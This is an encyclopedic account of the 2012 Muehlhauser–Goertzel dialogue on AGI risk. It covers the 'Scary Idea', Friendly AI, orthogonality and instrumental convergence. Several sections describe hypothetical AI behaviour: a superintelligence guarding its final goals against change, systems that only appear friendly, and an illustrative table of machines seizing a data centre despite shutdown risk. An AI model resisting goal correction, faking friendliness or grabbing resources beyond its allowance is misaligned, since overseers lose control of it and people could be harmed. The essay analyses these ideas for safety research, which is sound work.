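# The 2012 Muehlhauser–Goertzel dialogue on the danger of artificial general intelligence

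## The two men and how the exchange came about

The Muehlhauser–Goertzel dialogue is a written exchange from 2012 about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose intelligence is at least as broad as a human's. Luke Muehlhauser was then Executive Director of the Singularity Institute, a California non-profit that studied how to make such machines safe. Ben Goertzel was trying to build one. They published their messages on LessWrong, a discussion site about human reasoning and AI, as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) and *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012).

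The exchange is interesting largely because of who took part. In a Reddit Q&A that August, Muehlhauser called the Institute the largest organisation working to make smarter-than-human AI safe for society. Goertzel led a project that some of the Institute's followers expected to cause a catastrophe if it succeeded. He had also once held the title of Director of Research at the Institute, so he knew its arguments first-hand.

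### The terms of the debate

In a parallel dialogue with Wang (Muehlhauser and Wang 2012), Muehlhauser gave a working definition of AGI as systems that match or exceed human intelligence in virtually all domains of interest. He took intelligence to mean the capacity to use resources efficiently to shape the world according to one's preferences. Goertzel had long defined it similarly, as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, though by 2012 he had come to think this definition missed something. Neither definition restricts what the goals may be.

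An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. This dispute was mainly about extinction. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI until it far exceeds human ability. A "hard takeoff" is a very fast intelligence explosion, which would leave people little time to correct a mistake.

Friendly AI was the Institute's name for AGI designed from the start so that its goals stay good for humans. In a passage that Bill Hibbard quotes in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon describe it as AI with "a stable, desirable utility function". A utility function is a rule that scores possible outcomes so that an agent can aim for higher-scoring ones. Stability matters because a machine that can rewrite its own program might otherwise lose the goals its designers gave it.

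Both men also relied on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to other goals. Muehlhauser's example to Wang was a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to play through Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes. Its instrumental goals would include keeping the console switched on. Muehlhauser accepted that instrumental goals change as a machine learns, but he expected an advanced AGI to protect its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

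### Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Institute in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Their stated purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI themselves. Over the following decade the Institute ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of technology. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009, and it became a place to recruit supporters. The Institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013.

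According to Timelines, Muehlhauser started at the Institute as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November, though he dated his hiring to September. Muehlhauser (2015) recalled in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that he was reluctant to become director because it meant giving up a research position. He had led the Institute for about two months when he opened the dialogue in January 2012. By March he had co-written two introductory papers, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" and "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", along with an outline of open research problems in AI risk.

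Goertzel's complaints came from years of arguments with Yudkowsky, Salamon and others around the Institute, several of which took place before Muehlhauser arrived. Because of his short tenure, Muehlhauser was answering for statements he had not made and, in some cases, had not heard.

### Goertzel and OpenCog

Goertzel taught mathematics, computer science and cognitive science at universities in the United States, Australia and New Zealand before he went into the software industry. The dialogue introduces him as chairman of the AGI company Novamente and founder of the AGI conference series. Dambrot's June 2011 interview, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, lists him as chairman of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, research professor at Xiamen University in China and adviser to the Singularity Institute, among other posts.

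Goertzel's main AGI project was OpenCog, an open-source system that combined probabilistic reasoning, automated program learning and other methods. In 2011 his team was using it to control characters in virtual worlds. He told Dambrot that he thought he knew how to build a human-level thinking machine, though he could be wrong, and that following his plan for about a decade would produce one. In January 2012 he estimated that perhaps 50 percent of the design had been implemented. He expected the finished program to begin as a childlike mind that people would have to teach, much as parents and teachers bring up a child.

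Goertzel (2010) recounts in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that the Institute and Novamente provided the seed funding for OpenCog in 2008, and that the project used Novamente's software code. He took the title of Director of Research at the Institute during this period, but he says he directed no research there apart from OpenCog. The relationship weakened after Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar. The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and Goertzel gave up his title some time later but stayed on as an adviser.

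An undated Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, describes him as responsible for overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division, which suggests a wider role than he remembered. Timelines supports his narrower version and dates the post from 2007 to 2010. It also records that the Institute's official mission from 2007 to 2009 was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and that in 2010 this changed to developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI. The Institute had helped to pay for an AGI project but was now turning towards theory, while Goertzel continued trying to build AGI.

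### The quarrel of 2010

In the autumn of 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about his AI project, and people influenced by the Institute posted many objections in the comments. Several told him that building an AGI without a proof that it was friendly amounted to killing everyone, and that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel thought this commenter probably had no direct tie to the Institute, but others sent him similar views by email. After more correspondents asked him where he stood, he answered with his post of 29 October 2010.

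Goertzel's post gave the dispute its name, the "Scary Idea", which he defined as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for provably safe, or "Friendly", AGI is highly likely to end the human race against its will. He admitted that supporters phrased the claim in many ways, and his own wording varied too. Elsewhere in the post, and again in 2012, he wrote "almost sure" or "almost certain" instead of "highly likely". The difference matters because someone could accept the weaker version and reject the stronger. Muehlhauser did not object to the description, though, and in March 2012 he confirmed that the view was common at the Institute.

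Goertzel wrote in the same post that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, and that nanotechnology and biotechnology could too. But he objected to the further claim that a catastrophe from AGI was probable, for which he had found no clear published argument.

He also had a personal stake in this. In the dialogue he distinguished the Institute's leaders, with whom he was on friendly terms, from the "zealots" who left nasty comments on his blog, but he disliked hearing from anyone that he was on course to destroy humanity. He added that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument, rather than just an intuition, that it would probably do so.

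### The course of the exchange

The dialogue consists of sixteen messages. Muehlhauser wrote the first on 13 January 2012. The first five, up to 21 January, deal mainly with how to reason about the world, because he suspected that the two men's disagreement about AGI began there. In the fifth, he turned to AGI and asked whether a superintelligent machine with an absurd goal would change that goal, and whether the 2010 post still reflected Goertzel's views.

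Goertzel replied seven weeks later, on 10 March. He said that the post still gave his basic opinion, and that the Institute paid people to philosophise full time, whereas he had AGI to build and ran commercial software projects to pay his mortgage. Part 1 ends with four more messages, sent on 11 March and mostly about the Scary Idea. It appeared on LessWrong between that date and 31 March, when a user posted a draft essay in response, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*.

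LessWrong published Part 2 on 5 May. It begins with a message dated 11 April, is shorter than Part 1, and covers only the goals of superintelligent machines. The two men discussed these goals using "The Superintelligent Will", a paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. On 1 May Muehlhauser wrote that the dialogue had reached "the point of diminishing marginal returns" and left the last word to Goertzel, whose closing message is undated.

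The format favoured Goertzel in that the dialogue itself contains a fuller statement of his position than of the Institute's. Muehlhauser acted as interviewer and chose most of the topics, and he often answered objections by linking to longer texts that he, Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had written. Goertzel usually argued his case within the dialogue, at greater length.

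Muehlhauser held two similar conversations that April, one with Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, and the other with Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI*, an index he last updated in July 2012, lists both beside the exchange with Goertzel. Muehlhauser asked both men about a recommendation he never explicitly put to Goertzel, that the world should speed up AI safety research and slow down AI capabilities research. Wang answered that nobody yet had the evidence or argument to ask others to slow down. Hibbard took the technical dangers seriously but worried more about AI that served a rich and powerful few, and he thought it impossible to slow capabilities research.

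Muehlhauser replied to Hibbard that he still thought a delay was possible. A small number of people did the most promising AGI work, he wrote, and changing the minds of a few of them might put off key insights by years or decades. This suggests why a public argument with Goertzel could have mattered to him, although he and Hibbard do not discuss the Goertzel dialogue in those terms.

### Six shared statements

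Muehlhauser began his first message with six statements that he believed both men accepted. In paraphrase:

1. Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology can prevent it.
2. Merging with technology can enhance human beings.
3. Humanity is on a risky course in general, because powerful technologies can destroy it, people are often stupid, and they are unlikely to halt technological progress by choice.
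4. AGI will probably arrive this century.
5. AGI will completely transform the world, after either a slow or a hard takeoff. It is a potential existential risk, but if people handle it wisely it could be the best thing that ever happens to them.
6. Good results from AGI will require careful effort.

Goertzel disputed nothing on the list, and Muehlhauser told Wang in April that he and Goertzel had agreed on it. Wang also accepted it, depending on what "AGI" means. Hibbard accepted a slightly reworded version but cautioned that predictions are uncertain.

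The two men agreed on a good deal. Both expected machines of human-level intelligence within the lifetimes of people already born, and both thought such machines might kill everyone. Goertzel observed that many smart people were not yet convinced of what he called "plain vanilla Singularitarianism", the general expectation that superhuman AI is coming and will change everything. He mostly agreed with "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", the Institute's newest summary of its basic ideas, and for that reason found it rather unexciting. Even the doubt in the third statement that people would ever choose to stop matches the end of his 2010 post, where he wrote that humanity was not going to halt technological progress whatever he did with his own career.

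Their reasons for the fourth statement differed slightly. Muehlhauser stressed that the Institute's case did not depend on the accelerating trends that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used to predict when superhuman AI would arrive. Goertzel replied that any argument for AGI this century must rest on something similar, even if the details differ.

The agreement is also broad partly because the wording is loose, so two people could sign all six statements and still disagree about whether OpenCog should exist. "Potential existential risk" could mean a one in a hundred chance of disaster or a nine in ten chance. "Careful effort" could mean proving a design safe before anyone builds it, as the Institute's supporters wanted, or building simple AGIs and studying how they behave, as Goertzel proposed. The fifth statement explicitly leaves open the speed of takeoff, which determines how much time people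 would have to learn from early systems.

Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 for a research post at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had declined to recommend the Institute to donors in May 2012. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, says he joined in 2015 and leads its grants on AI governance and policy. Goertzel went on developing OpenCog and its successor, Hyperon. By the time of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020), he had founded SingularityNET, a decentralised marketplace for AI services, and become chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the company behind the humanoid robot Sophia.

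## How likely AGI is to destroy humanity, and what Friendly AI research is worth

### The intelligence explosion

Goertzel and the Institute disagreed much less about whether an intelligence explosion would happen than about how it would end. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", the paper Muehlhauser wrote with Salamon, makes three main claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
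2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

In the first part of the dialogue, Goertzel replied that most people who expect superhuman AI would accept all three claims. He found the third so hedged that it was "almost obvious", since "could destroy" covers a remote chance as well as a near certainty. He said people from the Institute had told him far more extreme things in person and by email. Muehlhauser answered that he had wanted to set out the basics first.

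Goertzel had already defended the second claim with the AI researcher Richard Loosemore in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). The paper starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, which could design better ones still. Loosemore and Goertzel called this "quite plausible".

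They were less sure how quickly it would happen. In his 2010 post, Goertzel wrote that a hard takeoff was possible but that he could not put confident odds on it. He thought it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that level to be "somewhat gradual". He did not expect a long wait afterwards. In *Superintelligence*, his 2015 review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, he put the gap between a human-level machine and a world-transforming one at significantly less than 16 years. On this view, people would have time to study AGI before it reached human level, but perhaps not much afterwards.

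By 2026 AI had begun to help improve AI. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, an essay from that year, Goertzel saw the early stages of self-improvement in coding agents that help build the next generation of coding agents. He wrote that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both started from the observation that AI was already speeding up AI development, and that in Anthropic's account people had a smaller part in the work at each stage. This fits the gradual approach he predicted, but it is little evidence of what would happen once machines could do the research without people.

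### The argument for the Scary Idea

Goertzel could not find a complete argument for the Scary Idea in 2010, so he put one together from conversations and online writings. It had four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may not be good enough, and its values may quickly drift into something with little regard for ours.
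3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel granted that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He wrote that human values were probably fairly robust, since they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. On the fourth premise, he had no strong sense of how a hard takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would turn out, and thought it would depend on features of the machine that researchers had yet to identify by experimenting with early systems.

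Someone who accepts all four premises may still not conclude that disaster is "highly likely". The argument has two uncertain steps, that a hard takeoff will occur and that it will lead to disaster. If each step had a 70 percent chance, the chance of both would be 49 percent. Other routes to disaster would add to that figure, but a supporter of the Scary Idea would have to argue for them separately.

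### Nobody builds a random mind

The first premise caused the most irritation. In 2010 Salamon gave a guest lecture in a class that Goertzel and his father taught at Rutgers University. As Goertzel remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its builders based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she answered that the odds of a random mind being friendly were effectively zero. He objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. She then argued only that the risk was not zero and that, with so much at stake, people should be very careful. Others at the Institute had answered him similarly.

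Goertzel proposed building a mind with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, though more inclined than a human to choose its actions rationally. People would raise it in a caring way and integrate it into society.

An example with invented figures shows why his objection works. Suppose there are a trillion possible minds and only 1,000 of them, or one in a billion, are friendly. One team's method can produce 1,000 different minds, each equally likely, and 900 of those are friendly, so its chance of success is 90 percent. Another team's method can also produce 1,000 equally likely minds, but only nine are friendly, so its chance is 0.9 percent. Each team's chance depends on the share of friendly minds among those its method can produce, so we can't tell which team is safe from the share among all possible minds, which is the same for both.

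The objection therefore removes a bad argument for the Scary Idea, but Goertzel would still need evidence about his own method to show that it is more like the first team's than the second's.

### Near misses

The Institute's second premise gave it a better argument. In the second part of the dialogue, Muehlhauser wrote that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly pursue the wrong things, since human wants are "complex and fragile" and people are confused even about their own. Values are complex if they consist of many separate things, and fragile if leaving one out can ruin the result. A machine that protected people's health and safety but gave no weight to their freedom might lock them up permanently.

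This argument applies to minds that people build on purpose and with good intentions. Suppose a good outcome requires an AGI to get twenty separate values right, and its builders have a 95 percent chance with each. If the chances are independent, the builders have only about a 36 percent chance of getting all twenty right. Whether the other 64 percent of cases are disasters depends on how fragile values are. If Goertzel was right that they are robust, most of those cases might be tolerable.

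In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm argued that it is difficult to specify what people want, using "intuition pumps" from moral philosophy, which are thought experiments meant to draw out a reader's intuitions. These make a reasonable case that human values are hard to write down, but they don't establish how likely a carefully taught machine is to learn those values badly.

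Kaj Sotala, who worked for the Institute, took on that question in the draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. He accepted Goertzel's complaint about random minds but argued that an AGI raised as Goertzel described would still have a very large chance of being unfriendly. He reasoned that people will at some point lose control of the machine's goals and behaviour, so to be friendly it must by then have goals based on concepts close enough to human ones. But human behaviour is compatible with many models of what people mean, and a machine without human learning biases would probably settle on a wrong one. Its concepts would also be hard to inspect, so its teachers could not tell a friendly AGI from one that only seemed friendly.

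One reader objected that a machine clever enough to be dangerous should be clever enough to work out what its makers meant. The reader pointed out that Google Maps sends people to the right restaurant without having human concepts. Sotala answered that a machine does not interpret its programming as a set of instructions, because the machine is its programming. People get hungry because of how evolution shaped them, and they do not stop getting hungry after working out what evolution was "trying" to achieve. His answer explains how a machine could understand its makers' intentions perfectly and still not act on them, but not why the mismatch must be large enough to kill everyone. For that, the argument relies mostly on the draft's central claim that subtle differences quickly become drastic ones.

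In his 2026 essay, Goertzel answered the near-miss argument more directly than he had in 2012. He distinguished two senses of alignment. An AGI that is aligned in the "warm" sense shares human goals, while one aligned in the "cold" sense may have quite alien goals but never does anything horrible to humans. He argued that avoiding catastrophe requires only cold alignment, which is a much smaller target than the whole of human value. This strengthens his case but leaves part of the difficulty, because a machine still needs a sound concept of what counts as horrible, and Sotala worried about exactly such concepts.

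### What Muehlhauser conceded

On 11 March 2012 Goertzel asked the Institute to do one of three things in public:

- repudiate the Scary Idea;
- present a rigorous argument that it is true; or
- say that it is a common intuition in the Institute's community and admit that no rigorous argument for it exists yet.

Goertzel was asking for a careful argument, not a mathematical proof. He wanted something like "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", in which the philosopher David Chalmers argued that an intelligence explosion is plausible. Goertzel suspected that if the Institute tried to write a similar paper for the Scary Idea, it would find huge holes in the argument.

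Muehlhauser replied the same day that the Scary Idea was "a commonly held view at the Singularity Institute" but that no published argument for it was clear and formal enough to satisfy him. He planned to write clear arguments for the Scary Idea, or for whatever he came to believe after formalising them.

This comes close to Goertzel's third option. Goertzel had wanted Muehlhauser to call the idea an intuition, but Muehlhauser called it a view, and he said that the argument for it was unpublished, not that it did not exist. He did not say that he doubted the idea, but he left room to change his mind. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response" and did not press the point.

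### Later attempts at a full argument

Other people wrote the longest of the later arguments. Sotala set his draft aside, telling a commenter that the Institute preferred to pay him for other work and that he would return to it eventually. Another reader had complained that the draft never defined AGI and that its numbered paragraphs made informal ideas look more rigorous than they were.

In 2010 Goertzel named Bostrom as one of the respected thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and by 2015 Goertzel read him as holding that superintelligence is very likely to lead to something like human extinction unless its makers meet extremely particular conditions, which is more or less the Scary Idea. He also credited Bostrom with the detail and force of "a top-notch analytic philosopher". By his own account, then, Bostrom had written the kind of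 work Goertzel had asked for in 2012.

Goertzel was not convinced. He allowed that the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky had "some logical foundation", but he thought the two men had shown that terrible outcomes were possible and then discussed them as if they were likely. He also thought the arguments applied only to AI that maximises a reward, not to AI in general.

Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, dealt with likelihood more openly. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get roughly a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10 percent. The first two premises are that people will be able to build the relevant systems and will have strong reasons to do so. A comparison with the Scary Idea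 should leave those two out, in which case his original figures give about 10 percent. That would be an enormous risk, but far from "almost certain".

Other writers have reached more alarming conclusions without relying on arguments about random minds. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argues in *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity* that disaster is likely if today's development methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

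Goertzel published a reply that autumn, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, and said its upshot was largely the same as that of his 2010 post. He accepted that nobody can be certain AGI will not kill everyone, but he saw no good reason to conclude from this that "everyone dies". He repeated that people will create "mind children" rather than pick minds at random. These would start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He added that fear could drive AGI development underground or put it in the hands of a small elite, and he considered both more dangerous than open development.

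A reader commented that Goertzel had overstated the book's thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies", which the reader took to mean systems that developers grow by training instead of designing piece by piece. If so, the reply about random minds doesn't address the thesis, because trained systems are not random either. The narrower thesis may also not apply to Hyperon, which Goertzel says he is building very differently from today's language models.

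Goertzel's 2026 essay is his most detailed account of what safety depends on. He names seven conditions, including whether AGI needs giant computers that governments can monitor, whether people can see what it is doing, how suddenly it improves, and whether someone can copy it and run the copy alone. He argues that Hyperon, running on a network with no single owner, does best on these conditions overall. He says the weakest points in his case are that an AGI a tenth as capable as the network might be enough for a terrorist group to design a bioweapon, that a state might rebuild the network's abilities elsewhere, and that rich participants might take over its governance. He still sees no reason to think catastrophe especially probable, but he gives no figure, so readers cannot tell how far his view is from Carlsmith's.

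### Theory first or building first

If the Scary Idea is true, people should not work on practical AGI projects or even publish theories of how to build one until they have a design they can prove safe. Goertzel drew this conclusion himself in 2010 and gave it as the reason the Institute's researchers were not trying to build anything. He later described Yudkowsky's work as involving two main problems: stating clearly what "friendly" means, and making an AGI keep its friendly goals while it becomes vastly more intelligent.

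Goertzel doubted that either had a usable solution. He argued that a proof would hold only under certain assumptions, including ones about physics that scientists may revise, and that "Friendliness" is too vague to define as a precise goal for a proof to refer to. Yudkowsky had proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, but Goertzel called it "incredibly infeasible". He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable.

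Yudkowsky concluded from the complexity of human values that people must solve the problem before they build anything powerful. Goertzel concluded from the same complexity that they could not solve it on paper, since people know their own values mostly through empathy and experience and would have to pass them on to a machine in the same way.

He proposed instead to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot maids, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, to pause, or to build a machine that guards against dangerous technology. He thought delay would also do harm, because people die every day of diseases that AGI might help to cure, and other dangerous technologies continue to advance.

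The Institute's supporters feared that one of the early systems would undergo a hard takeoff, which is why Goertzel's plan depends so much on gradual progress. The plan also assumes that lessons from a toddler-like machine will remain true of a superhuman one. Developing the theory before building avoids both problems, but only if the theory arrives in time and applies to the machines people actually build. In 2015 Goertzel observed that the Institute had hired excellent young mathematicians who were proving theorems about Friendly AI, but that none of the theorems yet had any particular practical implications.

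### GOLEM and the AI Nanny

Goertzel did some safety theory himself. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) describes the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, a structure with a specialised component for estimating probabilities that developers could wrap around many different AGI programs. It is meant to let a system become radically more intelligent while keeping its original goals. Goertzel offered an "informal but careful argument" that it might do so, not a proof.

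Goertzel had sketched the design by 2010 and thought it closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public. He also admitted that it would need far too much computing power to be practical, so it was not an alternative to OpenCog. More than a decade later he was still working on the same problem, judging by the title of his paper *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024). "Moderated goal evolution" means that goals can change in a controlled way, which is a looser aim than preserving them.

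Goertzel proposed an AI Nanny, a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would gain time by watching over humanity and stopping AGI or other technologies from going wrong. Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that building one would probably require solving the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically rewrites itself. If they are right, a Nanny is not a shortcut, because its builders must first solve one of the hardest parts of Friendly AI.

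Goertzel saw no reason why a Nanny would have to rewrite itself radically, since its designers could choose an architecture that was not built for that. Muehlhauser tended to accept Omohundro's argument that an advanced AI will want to improve itself, whatever its designers intended, because doing so helps it achieve its goals. The two men disagreed about the Nanny because they disagreed about Omohundro's argument, which they discussed next.

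Muehlhauser conceded the other points. He agreed that his paper had dismissed the Nanny too quickly and said the idea deserved several papers of its own. Goertzel had also taken offence at the paper's phrase "those of us working on AI safety theory", which seemed to exclude him. Muehlhauser said GOLEM and the Nanny were clearly AI safety ideas and promised to correct the wording before publication.

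### Can people raise an AI well?

Goertzel's practical hopes depended on how an AGI was raised. By his own admission in 2012, the most he could rationally argue was that OpenCog "might turn out benevolent if raised properly". Nobody could test this at the time, but by 2025 he thought language models had begun to provide some evidence.

Goertzel wrote that people can meaningfully influence how these models behave by training them, and he took this as a hint that machines can learn values. It is only a hint, because a model may behave as its trainers want in the situations they thought of and quite differently elsewhere. Such training would also be little protection against a machine that becomes more capable than its trainers.

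His 2026 essay adds two difficulties. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can train it further and undo its safety training. Goertzel also points out that most people who have caused massive destruction were not psychopaths and held broadly human values. A machine could therefore learn human values from good teachers and still do great harm.

Goertzel does not expect language models to become AGI, however, and he is designing Hyperon for self-understanding and moral agency. The same essay describes a goal system for Hyperon that is meant to survive repeated self-modification, and a plan to teach Hyperon through work in education and healthcare. But it reports no tests of what values Hyperon has learned.

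## Whether a superintelligence would keep a goal people find stupid

### The Mickey Mouse machine

Goertzel hoped that an AGI with a good upbringing would still have good goals once it became far more intelligent than people. He also doubted that a superintelligent machine could hold on to an absurd goal. In the first part of his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he gave the example they argued over, a machine that reshapes every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He wrote that such a machine could count as intelligent by his usual definition, but he felt that its goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and he wanted an account of intelligence that would reflect this.

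Muehlhauser answered that the goal was stupid only when judged by Goertzel's goals. He argued that a machine whose goal is to make Mickey Mouse shapes acts intelligently when it makes them, by either man's definition of intelligence. Goertzel complained that Muehlhauser was just insisting on his own view of intelligence. Muehlhauser said he would happily use another definition, and he restated the question without the word "stupid", asking whether a machine with a vastly superhuman ability to achieve its goals would decide to give up the goal of making Mickey Mouse shapes.

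He thought this unlikely. If the machine considered replacing its goal with curing disease, it would have to judge the change by its current goal, and the change would leave the universe with far fewer Mickey Mouse shapes. Greater intelligence would help the machine foresee this loss but would not give it a reason to accept the loss. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this tendency to protect one's final goals "goal-content integrity".

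Goertzel replied that a real machine might not run wholly on explicit goals. Working out which action best serves an explicit goal takes a lot of computation, so a practical mind would probably leave much of its behaviour to processes outside its deliberate control. Its goals might then drift without the machine deciding to change them. He had a "strong intuition" that a machine would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that the Institute had no rigorous argument that such a single-minded superintelligence was possible.

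Drift is a good answer to Muehlhauser, because his argument covers only what the machine would choose. But a machine that can foresee drift has a reason to guard against it. Goertzel's hopes for a well-raised AGI also depend on drift removing stupid goals and leaving kind ones in place, and he did not explain why it would.

Goertzel roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the universe and revise its top-level goals based on experience. This describes a machine that is open to changing its goals, but Muehlhauser was asking about one that has a reason to keep them.

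Bostrom allowed that an agent might sometimes change its final goals on purpose. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it, or become more compassionate because it already wanted to. It might also drop part of a complicated goal to save storage and processing. That resembles Goertzel's point about computation, but it gives an agent little reason to drop the Mickey Mouse goal, which is already simple.

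### What is possible and what is likely

Bostrom's paper was the main subject of the second part of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue. Its Orthogonality Thesis is that a mind could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He made a few exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also argued that the thesis could be true even if some goals are objectively wrong, because a machine could plan very well without understanding moral facts or caring about them.

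Goertzel granted that the thesis might be true but asked why anyone should care what is possible "in principle". He proposed instead an Interdependency Thesis, which holds that in the actual world, a system's level of intelligence strongly correlates with how likely it is to have particular final goals.

Both theses can be true. If half of all simple machines had a single crude goal, but only one in a thousand superintelligent machines did, intelligence and goals would be strongly correlated, as Goertzel expected. A superintelligence with a crude goal would still be possible. Bostrom noted that his thesis was about logical possibility and did not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The Institute therefore needed a further argument about which goals are likely to establish the Scary Idea.

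The Interdependency Thesis doesn't establish that AGI would be safe, either. Nearly all superintelligent machines might pursue physics research and be indifferent to people. Their intelligence and goals would then be closely correlated, but a planet covered in physics experiments could be as deadly to humans as one covered in Mickey Mouse shapes.

Bostrom's one claim about likelihood was that it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. Goertzel objected that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. He added that calculating pi is fairly simple and may not need superintelligence, so a superintelligence with this goal would very likely end up with a "less idiotic" one.

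A LessWrong reader replied that people happily devote their lives to pi, and that the work draws on statistics, algorithm design and the building of supercomputers. The reader was right that a simple goal can use great intelligence. The digits of pi never end, so a machine whose goal is to compute as many as possible can always benefit from a faster method or more computers. But mathematicians who love pi also care about other things, so they do not show that a mind could become superintelligent while caring only about pi.

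Later experiments give some support to Goertzel's idea that a machine may lose the goal its makers intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also developed the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The new goal was little more sensible than the old one. Thorstad points out that the agent was very simple and doubts that systems with much broader training would make the same mistake.

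### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

Muehlhauser's case that a machine would protect its goals came from Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems will tend to have certain "basic drives" unless these are "explicitly counteracted". Bostrom preferred not to call them drives, because the word suggests a psychological urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, he observed, but filing them helps with many of their goals.

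Bostrom's version is the Instrumental Convergence Thesis. It holds that some means, such as staying in existence, would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Other writers' examples include gaining resources and information.

In this example with invented numbers, three machines have unrelated goals, and each gets 100 points if it succeeds. With the computers they have, their chances of success are 10, 20 and 5 percent. Seizing a large data centre would raise these to 40, 60 and 50 percent. An attempt to seize it works 80 percent of the time. Otherwise, people switch the machine off and it scores nothing. The last two columns show the results if the machine's goal also includes a penalty for trying to take other people's property.

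| Final goal | Expected points without the data centre | Expected points from trying to seize it | With a 20-point penalty | With a 50-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | 10 | 32 | 12 | −18 |
| Cure a disease | 20 | 48 | 28 | −2 |
| Build Mickey Mouse statues | 5 | 40 | 20 | −10 |

Without a penalty, all three machines do better by trying to seize the data centre, although none of them values it for its own sake. They still try with a 20-point penalty, but not with a 50-point penalty.

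Thorstad makes the same point about people. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He therefore separates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they would pursue power. He finds that the leading arguments do not establish the still stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

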